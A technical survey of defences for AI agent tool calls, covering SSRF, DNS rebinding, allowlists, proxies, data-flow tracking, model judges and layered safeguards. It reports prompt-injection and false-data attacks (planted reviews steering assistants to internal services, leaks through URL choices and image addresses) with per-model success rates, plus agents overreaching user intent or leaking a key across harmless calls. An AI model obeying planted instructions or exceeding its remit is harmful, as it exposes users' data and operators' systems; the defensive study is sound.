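In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake. The five cases fit the prediction, but he was looking for this type of flaw, so they don't show how common it is. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), the same researcher's proposal to the internet's standards body, claims that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. This is overstated, because the specification does require servers to validate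 tool inputs. But that requirement is general and doesn't specify checking the resolved address or the redirects.

### DNS rebinding against a local tool server

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the tool server sends a request to an address it should not reach. DNS rebinding can also let a web page in the user's browser send requests to a tool server on the user's own machine.

Suppose the user opens a page on `games.example` while a local MCP server is running. The browser normally lets the page's scripts read responses only from `games.example`. If the site's owner changes the domain's DNS answer to the loopback address, the browser can send a script's next request to the user's machine while still treating it as a request to `games.example`. The script can then call the local server's tools and read the results.

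No model wrote this request, and a filter on the tool's outgoing requests wouldn't see it, so the local server needs its own protection. Because the request still names `games.example` as its host, the server can block it by refusing any host name it doesn't recognise. Model Context Protocol also suggests requiring a token, or connecting the agent and the server through standard input and output, which leaves no network port for a web page to reach.

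Google's Toolbox had both this problem and SSRF. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-11624* reports that version 0.25.0 added a list of allowed hosts. By default, the list permits every host and the server only prints a warning. This keeps existing installations working but leaves them exposed until someone fills in the list.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) describes a related mistake. The developers had added a setting to control which websites could read the server's responses, but one older type of connection still sent a fixed header that allowed every website. Google's later lists of IP ranges for outgoing requests would not have fixed either problem.

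### An allowlist in the prompt

An operator could also put the allowlist in the model's instructions and tell the model to refuse other addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (August 2026) with TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant they built without URL checks in its code. Its only tool fetches any URL the model supplies. An administrative service on the same machine accepts only local requests, so the tool can reach it but outsiders can't.

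In four direct attacks, the researchers typed a request into the chat. They tried to make the assistant test whether a network port was open, read user records, change or delete records, and send a request that returned an empty reply. In the indirect attack, they put the instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an ordinary user asked about the event. They ran ten trials for each model and attack in April 2026. The table gives the number that succeeded:

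| Model | Port | User records | Changing data | Empty reply | Planted review, with allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

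The four direct columns show results without the allowlist. When the researchers added it to the prompt, all four direct attacks failed on every model. The indirect attack still succeeded every time on Llama 3.3 but failed on the other six models.

Without the allowlist, the indirect attack had succeeded six times on Llama and five times on GPT-oss. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the allowlist strengthened the attack on Llama. But for the allowlist test they also changed the planted review to claim that the list had been extended, and this new wording may explain the rise from six successes to ten.

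Zero successes in ten trials is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the trials had been independent, a true success rate of 26% would produce no successes about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). They weren't independent, because each set of ten ran in a single conversation, with the model's earlier refusals in its context. For most of the attacks, the researchers also counted a success only if the assistant repeated the fetched data to the user, so a request that was sent but not mentioned counted as a failure.

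A planted review can lead the model to ignore an allowlist in its prompt, but it can't change one in the tool's code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider such application checks the most important protection. They recommend that the application build each URL from a validated event identifier and that the network block outgoing connections by default. They did not test either defence.

The first recommendation would suit TicketOracle well, because the model can't supply an administrative address to a tool that accepts only an event identifier. The researchers also advise that administrative services require a login instead of trusting every program on the same network. Even if a request reached the service, it would then fail unless the tool had a suitable credential.

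### Data that leaves in an allowed address

An allowlist prevents data leaks only if no listed site accepts data from strangers, and many useful sites do. Suppose the shop allows `forms.example` because its supplier takes orders there. Anyone can create a form on that site, so the agent could send a customer's details to someone else's form. That request and a real order go to the same permitted host and public IP address, and both pass all seven steps. The operator can restrict the allowlist entry to the supplier's form, or replace the general tool with one that can submit only that form.

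A list of allowed sites doesn't work for an agent that researches the open web, because nobody can list every site it may need. A partial measure is to let the agent fetch only URLs that appeared, character for character, in the user's request or in something the agent has read. The model then can't leak private data, such as a phone number, by adding it to a URL.

But even a choice among ready-made addresses carries information. Suppose a page has 32 links, one for each county in Ireland, and an instruction to open the one for the customer's county. The site's owner learns the county from the link the agent opens. A choice among *N* addresses carries at most log₂ *N* bits, which is five bits here. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so seven such choices would be enough to send it. A limit on the number of fetches slows this leak but doesn't prevent it.

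Data can leave in an image's address without a tool call. If a chat program displays images from the model's answers, it may fetch that address as soon as the answer appears. A filter on tool calls doesn't check that request, so the chat program needs its own allowlist for image addresses.

### In-process checks and outbound proxies

The seven steps run inside the tool's own process. An operator can also send outgoing requests through a proxy, a separate program that makes the connections for the tool. Model Context Protocol recommends this for software that runs on servers and names Smokescreen as an example. The tool gives the proxy a host name and port, and the proxy looks up the name, checks the resulting IP address and connects to it.

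This design avoids several of the problems above. The proxy connects to the address it has checked, so a later DNS change has no effect. A redirect to another host produces a new request, which the proxy checks like any other. The proxy also receives the host name that the client has already extracted from the URL, so it doesn't have to parse the URL itself and risk getting a different host.

| Test | Markdownify's repair | All seven steps in the tool | Outbound proxy |
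|---|---|---|---|
| DNS answer changes to an internal address | fetched | refused | refused |
| Public site redirects to an internal address | fetched | refused | refused |
| Parsers find different hosts | depends on the client | avoided by using one parser | checks the client's choice |
| Allowed site accepts data from anyone | fetched | fetched | fetched |

A proxy also covers every library that uses it, including code written without SSRF in mind. JPMorgan's unchecked tool could not have reached internal addresses through a proxy that blocked them. But this works only if programs can't bypass the proxy. Some ignore proxy settings, and many are set to skip the proxy for loopback addresses. A firewall therefore has to block direct connections, and the tool should run in a container or virtual machine where its loopback address doesn't lead to anything sensitive.

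A proxy has less information about each request than the tool does. With HTTPS, it can normally read the host and port but not the path or the values after it, so it can't tell the supplier's form from a stranger's on the same host. It can decrypt the traffic if the operator makes the tools trust its certificate, but then it can also read every password they send. If all the shop's agents share one allowlist, the agent that reads price lists can also contact the newsletter service that another agent needs. Giving each agent its own allowlist and proxy credential prevents this.

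Letting the application build the URL is the best protection for a tool that needs only a few sites. A general page-fetching tool needs the proxy and firewall to keep it away from internal services, because in-process checks have failed too often to be the only barrier. The tool's own check is still useful for restricting paths and explaining refusals to the model.

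## Well-formed calls that should still be refused

The checks described so far judge a call by its form, meaning what the argument contains, how it parses, or which file or machine it names. Some harmful calls have nothing wrong with their form. The argument has four steps:

1. A check of form bases its verdict on the argument and the current state of the interpreter.
2. Whether a call is authorised can also depend on who asked for it, for what purpose, and where its data came from.
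3. Two calls can therefore match in text and state even though only one is authorised.
4. A check of form gives both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

The check computes *F*(*a*, *s*) from the argument *a* and the state *s*, but the right answer, *R*(*a*, *s*, *c*), can also depend on the context *c*. If *R* differs between two contexts for the same *a* and *s*, no *F* is right in both.

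A well-formed call may need to be refused even if the parser is perfect and there is no attacker or bug. A fixed rule can refuse some of these calls every time, such as reading the access keys in a cloud metadata service, because no customer's request could justify them. For other calls, the check needs more context to decide.

### One salary query, two people

Suppose the shop's agent sends this query to the staff database:

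```
SELECT name, salary FROM staff WHERE department = 'Sales'
```

A payroll officer asks the agent for these figures to prepare the May wages. Later, a stranger finds the agent's chat window and asks for the same figures, and the model writes the same query. The query is a single valid statement that only reads data and calls no functions, so a syntax-tree allowlist that permits the table accepts it both times. Database roles can distinguish the two requests only if the agent uses a different database account for each person.

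Many agents don't have the information to tell these requests apart. *SudoBench* (2026) audited four systems for running agents, all from the OpenClaw family, which connects agents to chat channels. These systems check who sent a message before passing it to the agent, but don't use the sender's identity after that. Without further context, models received byte-for-byte identical input for the benchmark's permitted and forbidden cases, and they carried out unauthorised requests.

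Supplying the context helped, but models still failed on some authorised requests. When they gave a reason, they most often said that the resource was sensitive, for example "this is HR data". The payroll officer could get the same answer. A filter can't correct this mistake, because it can only block calls that the model makes.

Knowing who is asking isn't always enough, because the payroll officer might run the same query out of curiosity about a colleague's pay. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which decides whether the caller may take this action. An access token that permits sending email, for example, doesn't specify the recipient or the task. Moving the check closer to the data makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information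 about the task.

### Harmless calls that do harm together

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for an online service. Each call is harmless on its own, but together they leak the key. The researchers at Brown University observed this with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku.

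The publishing command is the same whether the copied file contains a key or only a debugging setting, so a filter that checks only the command must refuse both or allow both. A filter could also scan the project for keys first, but it would catch only the keys it recognises.

Adam and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. A program analyses the tool's source code and lists the effects the tool can have, such as writing files or contacting the network. The tool's developer then wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox, which receives a new policy with every call. Once the project contains a key, the policy for the publishing call can cut off the network, or it can hide the configuration file so that the rest of the project still gets published.

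The researchers replayed recorded sessions for three scenarios. Each had one version that the user wanted and one with an unwanted effect:

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a policy for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

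Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often the method works, and the prototype handles only tools written in Rust. The experiment also relied on having a correct policy for each call. Producing that policy, which includes working out whether a file is sensitive, may well be the harder problem.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched 10,121 MCP servers, with 90,200 tools in total, for dangerous combinations of tools. Their program, SCAN-MCP, has a model summarise what each tool takes in and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model then judges whether the first could supply or enable the second, and fixed rules discard implausible chains. A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so one with 22 tools has 462.

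SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) concerned chains of tools. Most of these reports remain unconfirmed. In a random sample of 100 servers, analysts reproduced 19 of the 20 reported chains on an isolated machine. They then ran only the last tool in each chain from the same starting state, and none of the 19 harmful effects occurred. The last call was harmful only because of what earlier calls had set up. On one server, the command tool blocked certain programs by name but didn't check files that another tool had written.

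The 19 chains came from only nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample, so the high confirmation rate may not apply to those servers. SCAN-MCP looks for chains only within a single server, so it would miss the leaked key if the file tool and the GitHub tool belonged to different servers.

Rules that check one call at a time can miss attacks made of individually permissible steps. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec, which uses hand-written rules of this kind, did not react to such attacks. The paper's own monitor, DART, uses the model's internal states to follow the whole sequence. It reduced the average attack success rate across six models from 84% to 25%.

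### A requested action with false data

Sometimes the user did request the action, but a value in the call is wrong. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that text planted in a tool's results can make a model mistake an attacker's data for trusted details, such as the name of a message's sender. If the shop asked its agent to confirm an order with a supplier, the agent might send a valid confirmation to the wrong person.

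The researchers sanitised the tool results by removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from text that outsiders could write. In JSON data, attack success across six models fell from 31–43% to 0–3%. But the models' accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72%, because sanitising damaged useful content such as web addresses and file paths.

Sanitising works better for a database because its parser gives special meaning to only a few characters. A model has no fixed grammar, so the researchers had to remove many more characters. Adding a random label to the genuine field names did less damage. Attack success again fell to 0–3%, and accuracy on harmless questions was 74–84%.

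The researchers also tested complete agents, using GPT-5.2 and 108 attacks. With no added defence, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 86.5% of harmless tasks. Random labels reduced attack success to 28.7% and task completion to 83.3%. The labels didn't help when the agent had to process a whole list, for example to add up transactions, because it included the false entry along with the real ones.

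### Narrower tools and a policy for each task

One response to this argument is to give the agent fewer or narrower tools. If the customer chatbot has no tool that returns salaries, a stranger can't get them from it, however the request is worded. The payroll officer can have a separate agent with a tool that returns only the current pay run. This works well for predictable jobs. But a coding agent may need to both copy configuration files and publish projects, and removing either ability would make it much less useful.

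A policy for each task can restrict the agent without permanently removing tools. In *Sapien* (2026), a model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation before the agent starts work, and text that the agent reads later can't change it. The system checks every call against the policy and returns refusals to the agent, which can correct itself without interrupting the user. For a request to publish a project, the policy might permit access to one folder and one GitHub repository.

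Such a policy depends on how clear the request is. "Sort out the May invoices" could mean filing them or paying them. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for rules that take earlier calls into account, acknowledges that a monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. Even a monitor that follows its rules correctly can approve a wrong address if someone has tampered with the trusted directory that supplied it.

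In tests by Choi and colleagues, a policy system called Progent reduced attack success from 49.1% to 22.2%. The loss in task completion was small, and the agent still completed 81.4% of harmless tasks. Progent blocked attacks when its policy restricted the value that the attacker had changed.

### Tracking where data came from

Another approach is to label each piece of data with its source and keep the label as the data moves between tools. If *S*(*x*) is the set of sources behind a value *x*, and *P*(*d*) is the set of sources whose data may go to destination *d*, the rule is:

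Send *x* to *d* if and only if *S*(*x*) ⊆ *P*(*d*)

In the GitHub example, the copied configuration file keeps the label "private". Public repositories don't accept private data, so the publishing call fails even if the agent has renamed the file.

Labels can also take purpose into account. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that gets the purpose from the active task and the destination from the tool's registration, so nothing the model writes can change either. For example, a company might be allowed to use a customer's income to calculate a premium for financing, but not for marketing. The monitor would block a marketing call that contains the premium, even if the income itself doesn't appear.

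*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes requiring each call to fit the user's goal, follow from the task's earlier steps and take its values from acceptable sources. A value that first arrived in outside text doesn't become trustworthy by appearing again in a later tool result.

Models rephrase what they read, so a system that looks for a customer's exact income won't find it if the model has written "comfortably off" instead. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* doesn't cover arbitrary paraphrases. A stricter system can label everything the data may have influenced, including the agent's choice of what to do next, but then it blocks much more.

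Choi and colleagues measured this trade-off with CaMeL, a data-tracking system. Its strict version stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, less than half its usual rate. The normal version let 23.1% of attacks through, which the researchers traced to a bug that lost some labels. Tracking therefore seems best suited to a few kinds of valuable data with predictable destinations, such as keys and salaries. It is a poor fit for an assistant that has to combine information from many sources.

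### Model judges

A model judge can compare a call with the user's request without anyone writing a rule for that case. In *ToolFence* (2026), the judge receives the request, the proposed tool and its arguments. It can also receive a label showing whether each argument came from the user, a tool or the model. It refuses the call when it is uncertain. Including up to twelve recent successful calls in its input helps it detect harm that builds up over several steps.

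Model judges are already in wide use. On most subscription plans, Claude Code now sends each tool call to a classifier by default instead of prompting the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic designed the classifier to catch dangerous actions that don't match the user's intentions.

gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's test results from the launch in March. On 10,000 real tool calls, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about one call in 250. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The judge's first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these cases but wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

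A judge also needs context. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the environment. In the salary example, a judge that receives only the request and the query can't tell the payroll officer from the stranger. The application has to supply a verified identity, since anyone can type "I work in payroll".

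False data is particularly hard for a judge to detect, because the action matches the request. Choi and colleagues tested a judge called AlignmentCheck, which approved 94 of the 108 attacks. It referred the other 14 to a person, but identified the planted data as the reason for only one of them. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time, barely less often than with no defence.

### Asking the model to reconsider

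SpellSmith, the defence by Shi and colleagues, tries to stop the model from making dangerous calls. It estimates a tool's risks from its name, description and arguments, then adds those risks to the description, along with the kinds of request to refuse. Before a call runs, the model has to reconsider the user's request, the choice of tool and the arguments.

The researchers tested SpellSmith with 792 attack prompts for 130 tools, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack succeeded:

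| Text added to the tool description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Description of the wrong risk | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Risk identified by SpellSmith | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Most of the improvement comes from the model reconsidering. Describing the wrong risk worked almost as well as describing the right one, so the added text may mainly make the model more cautious in general. The final rate of 0.04% is consistent with a single success across all prompts, with three trials per prompt.

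The researchers did not measure how many harmless calls the model refused. A model that refused every call would score 0% on this test, so the result can't show whether SpellSmith leaves an agent useful.

The experiments also provide little evidence about newer models, which may refuse more of these prompts without help, leaving less for SpellSmith to improve, or may respond differently to the warnings. The prompts used ten known persuasion strategies, but the experiments did not include attackers who revised their prompts after seeing how the model reconsidered its calls. SpellSmith gives the model advice but cannot block a call itself, so an attacker who persuades the model during both steps gets through.

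### Trimming arguments and cleaning results

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, place one model before the tool and another after it, and call the pair "firewalls". The Minimizer receives the user's task, the tool description and the arguments, and removes private information that the task doesn't need from the arguments. If the shop's agent asks a courier for a price and includes the customer's date of birth, the Minimizer should delete the date of birth. The Sanitizer removes suspected instructions from the tool's result before the agent reads it.

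They tested both on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The Minimizer stopped many attempts to send private data out, but it also deleted details that tasks needed. Adding it to the Sanitizer didn't measurably improve security, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell by another 16 percentage points. On these figures, the Sanitizer alone is the better choice, although it doesn't protect against a model that reveals too much by mistake, and the Minimizer might.

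Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the zero doesn't prove safety, because the benchmarks are too weak and sometimes measure the wrong thing. In AgentDojo, some attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the items on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Some tasks also count as failures if the agent sends the right message and then an extra one. With no defence in place, correcting these faults raised task completion under attack from 61% to 72%.

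Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 74% to 9%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure whether the agent completes its tasks, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

The researchers then attacked their own defence in three stages. In the last, a model revised its attempts after each failure. On AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, the attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0% to 30%. The rate against PromptArmor, a rival defence with a published rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, reached 75.5%.

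The tests by Choi and colleagues support the complaint about weak attacks. With no added defence, only 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 existing attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2. When the researchers planted false data instead of instructions, 49.1% of attacks succeeded against the same model.

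## Whether several layers protect better than one

Every check described so far lets some harmful calls through, so the usual advice is to run several, which security engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines it as having multiple protections, so that a system can stay safe even if some of them fail. Few people who recommend layers measure what each one adds, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises them for not saying what a layer is worth.

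### The arithmetic

The argument for layers has four steps:

1. Each layer misses some share of harmful calls.
2. A harmful call gets through only if every layer misses it.
3. The layers' misses are independent, so knowing that one layer missed a call says nothing about whether the next will.
4. The share that gets through is therefore the product of the layers' miss rates.

Three layers that each miss 10% would let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of harmful calls, or 0.1%.

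If three layers each miss 10% of harmful calls and their misses are independent, all three together miss 0.1%. They miss far more if they share a blind spot. Suppose all three miss the same 8% of harmful calls, and each misses another 2% independently of the others. Outside the blind spot, all three miss the same call only about once in 100,000 harmful calls, so the total is just over 8%. The second and third layers have then reduced the misses only from 10% to 8%, and about 80 times as many harmful calls get through as they would if all misses were independent.

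Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

Joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 10% and *ρ* is 0.5, together they let through 5.5%, compared with 1% if *ρ* is zero and 10% with one layer alone. A second layer helps whenever it catches anything the first one misses, but it may help much less than it would if their misses were independent.

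### What makes two layers different

Suppose the shop's agent may read the database but not change it. Four layers could help enforce this:

| Layer | What it examines | How a harmful query can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern list | the wording of the query | the list's author didn't foresee the wording |
| Database engine preparing the query | the number of statements | a single statement does the damage |
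| Database role | the account's privileges for each operation | the account has a privilege it doesn't need |
| Operating system | the server's files and connections | the damage stays inside the database |

These layers rely on different information, so one mistake rarely disables them all. An unusually worded query may get past the pattern list, but it can still do only what the database account is permitted to do.

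Running two pattern lists amounts to running one longer list. Both check the same text, and their authors probably worked from the same published attacks. A wording that neither author foresaw passes both.

Layers that look different can also share a weakness. If a syntax-tree filter and a query rewriter use the same parser, a string that the parser misreads can defeat both. If two checks both run in the agent framework, a call that doesn't go through the framework avoids both.

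### How often layers miss the same calls

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the independence assumption on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The layers were a set of 174 text patterns and four model judges. The table shows two of the pairs, counting a referral to a person as a catch:

| Pair | Misses of each layer alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
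|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

*P* is the joint miss rate, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The patterns and the judge are equivalent to about 2.1 independent layers, but the two judges are equivalent to only 1.3. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. All five layers together missed two of the 560 actions, whereas the product of their miss rates predicts about 0.002.

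Some actions may be hard for any model to recognise as dangerous. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how difficulty is scored.

A layer's score on its own did not reliably predict how much protection it added to the other layers. An extra set of patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but the judges would have stopped all the newly caught actions anyway. An operator considering another layer should therefore test it on the calls that the existing layers miss.

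Yang does not claim that patterns and judges are independent, because the data are also compatible with a moderate link. The actions didn't come from an attacker adapting to the layers, and Yang also developed the pattern set. The patterns missed about 6% of dangerous actions on two collections that had helped shape them, but 52.9% on a third, which covered cloud services and software delivery. Even if the two layers are independent, one that misses half the dangerous calls can only halve the number that the other lets through.

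The separation was also weaker on another team's collection of risky shell scripts. Every layer missed most of the scripts, and the patterns and judges missed the same ones more often than expected by chance.

### Every layer has to check the same value

The multiplication also assumes that every layer checks the call that finally runs. Suppose the shop's payment tool has a limit of 1,000 euros and the model writes the amount as "1,500". A gateway that treats the comma as a decimal point reads this as 1.50 euros and approves the payment. The payment service treats the comma as a thousands separator and pays 1,500 euros. A second check that reads the comma as the gateway does wouldn't help, because it too would check a payment of 1.50 euros instead of the real one.

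As with web addresses, the remedy is to convert each argument once and pass the result, here the number 1500 rather than text, to every layer and to the tool. If a layer rewrites the argument, for instance to restrict a query to one customer's rows, the checks have to run again on the new version.

When a person approves a call, the program can store a fingerprint of that exact call and refuse to run one whose fingerprint differs. The tool still has to make its own final check when it opens a file or connects to a web address.

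### AEGIS, a pipeline for all four destinations

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a filter for database queries, file paths, shell commands and outgoing data. Published in March 2026, it works in five steps:

1. A small library modifies the agent's client software so that it pauses at each tool call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway. It supports 14 agent frameworks.
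2. The gateway extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 pieces. If anything is left over, it flags the call as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns. What the text contains counts for more than the tool's name, so a query is treated as a query even in a tool called `summarise`.
4. It checks the call against the operator's policies, which are written as schemas.
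5. It refuses calls that violate a policy, holds other high-risk calls for a person and lets the rest run.

While a call is on hold, the agent can't run other tools or continue generating. The reviewer sees the full arguments and the reasons for the hold, and has five minutes to decide. AEGIS signs a record of each decision and links it to the previous record, so later tampering is detectable.

Yuan and colleagues tested the filter on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them:

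| Category | Patterns | Test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 7 | 11 |
| Path traversal | 4 | 7 |
| Shell injection | 4 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 11 |
| Sensitive files | 2 | 6 |
| Outgoing data | 1 | 2 |
| Personal data | 1 | 0 |
| Text hidden by deep nesting | handled in step 2 | 3 |

The test shows that the patterns work on the techniques they were written for, which is useful when a developer later changes the code, but it doesn't measure how many attacks AEGIS would miss in use. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, and they acknowledge that unfamiliar variants may get through. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, a filter that misses 6% of attacks would catch all 48 about one time in twenty. The jump in Yang's results from 6% to 52.9% shows how much a pattern set's score can depend on where the test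 cases come from.

The test also doesn't show what each layer contributes, because Yuan and colleagues didn't run the steps separately. The patterns and the policies may overlap heavily, since the paper's sample policy for read-only access is itself a keyword list. Human review is the only step that works very differently from the others.

It isn't clear how many of the 48 blocked calls depended on human review. Step 5 sends a call to a person if it matches a dangerous pattern but violates no policy, although some of the paper's examples show outright refusals. This matters when comparing filters, because counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions in Yang's study.

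AEGIS doesn't check calls made outside the modified client software. If the agent writes and runs a script that connects to the shop's database, AEGIS checks the call that starts the script, but not the queries the script sends. It also doesn't check queries from other programs that connect to the same database. A database role with narrow permissions covers both cases, because every query has to reach the database engine.

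### False refusals add up

AEGIS wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were SQL queries with an OR condition, like the clerk's request for customers in Cork or Galway. That sounds like a small nuisance, but an agent may make dozens of calls in one task. If *f* is the false refusal rate and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in *n* calls is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

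At a rate of 1.2% per call, the chance of at least one such case in 50 calls is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. Six cases in 500 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%, so the chance over 50 calls could be between 20% and 73%.

The calls in a real task aren't independent, and AEGIS's mistakes all had the same cause. An agent that writes reports from a database could trigger the rule constantly, while one that only reads files might never trigger it, so an average over mixed calls describes neither agent well.

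Extra layers increase false refusals, because any one of them can refuse a call. Three layers that each wrongly refuse 1.2% of calls, independently of one another, would together wrongly refuse 3.6%, and the chance of at least one false refusal in 50 calls would be 84%. Layers that overlap usually share some of these mistakes, so each extra layer adds fewer false refusals but also less protection. Estimates based on separate tests of each layer can also be too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a false refusal rate of 83% for a set of chatbot safeguards on prompts meant to provoke such mistakes, compared with 60% predicted from the individual layers.

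An agent can still finish its task after a false refusal. If the error message mentions the OR condition, the agent can replace `city = 'Cork' OR city = 'Galway'` with `city IN ('Cork', 'Galway')`, which means the same thing. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools instead.

### The order of the checks

If each layer can only block a call, and all the layers check the same value, their order doesn't affect which calls get through. It does affect how much time and computation the checks use, so the fastest and simplest usually go first, and it determines which error message the agent receives.

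The order of the layers matters more when an early layer can approve a call and skip the rest. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system whose first layer sends only 3.1% of its decisions to a model judge. This makes the system rely less on a judge that planted text might manipulate, but the judge can't catch calls that an earlier layer has wrongly approved.

In *MCP-Guard*, Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025) arrange three stages in order of increasing computation. The first compares text with patterns, the second is a small neural network trained to detect attacks, and the third is a language model. Later stages can catch attacks that earlier ones miss, but they cannot reverse a refusal. The researchers therefore narrowed the patterns until these raised few false alarms, although the patterns then missed most attacks.

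| Stages | Attacks caught | Alarms that were real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 38.9% | 97.7% |
| Neural detector | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Patterns and neural detector | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| All three, average of eight language models | 98.5% | 81.8% |
| All three, with Llama 3 8B | 98.8% | 92.2% |

The patterns added only half a percentage point to what the neural detector caught. If the two layers' misses had been independent, together they would have missed 4% of attacks, but they missed 6%. The patterns mostly matched attacks that the detector would have caught anyway, so their main benefit was to save work.

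Adding the language model caught more attacks, but it also increased false alarms with all eight models, although Xing and colleagues intended this stage to reduce them. Given the mix of items in the test, the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flagged rose from about 3% to an average of about 16%. Those items were tool descriptions rather than tool calls, so the rates may be quite different for a filter that checks arguments.

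Fixed checks can add very little when the attacks are well formed. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests layered protection for groups of cooperating agents. Fixed checks on routing, format and permitted capabilities reduced attack success only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Guards around each agent reduced it to 7.8%, and adding checks on the meaning of messages lowered it to 5.1%. In one case, a task to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The request passed the fixed checks, but a policy on permitted topics stopped it.

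### Where existing products add protection

An operator can buy several products and still leave part of the system uncovered. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 kinds of attack by which of six parts of an MCP system should stop them: the model, the application around it, the client software, the tool server, the network connection or the registries that distribute tools. For each attack, it names a primary defence at the earliest point where someone can prevent the attack, and a secondary defence that limits the damage if the first fails.

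They then assessed which attacks 13 existing defences could address. Coverage was best for registries, where one product, ToolHive, covered every attack. No product covered more than half of the attacks on tool servers, or more than 38% of those on the application. Only three of the 13 covered any of the network attacks, according to the paper's table, though its text gives the number as one.

Four of the products only scan tool descriptions and settings before the agent runs. An operator who installed all four would get four reports on much the same material and no check on live calls. The study can't show how well any of the products work, because Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted an attack as covered if a product was in a position to stop it, without testing whether it did.

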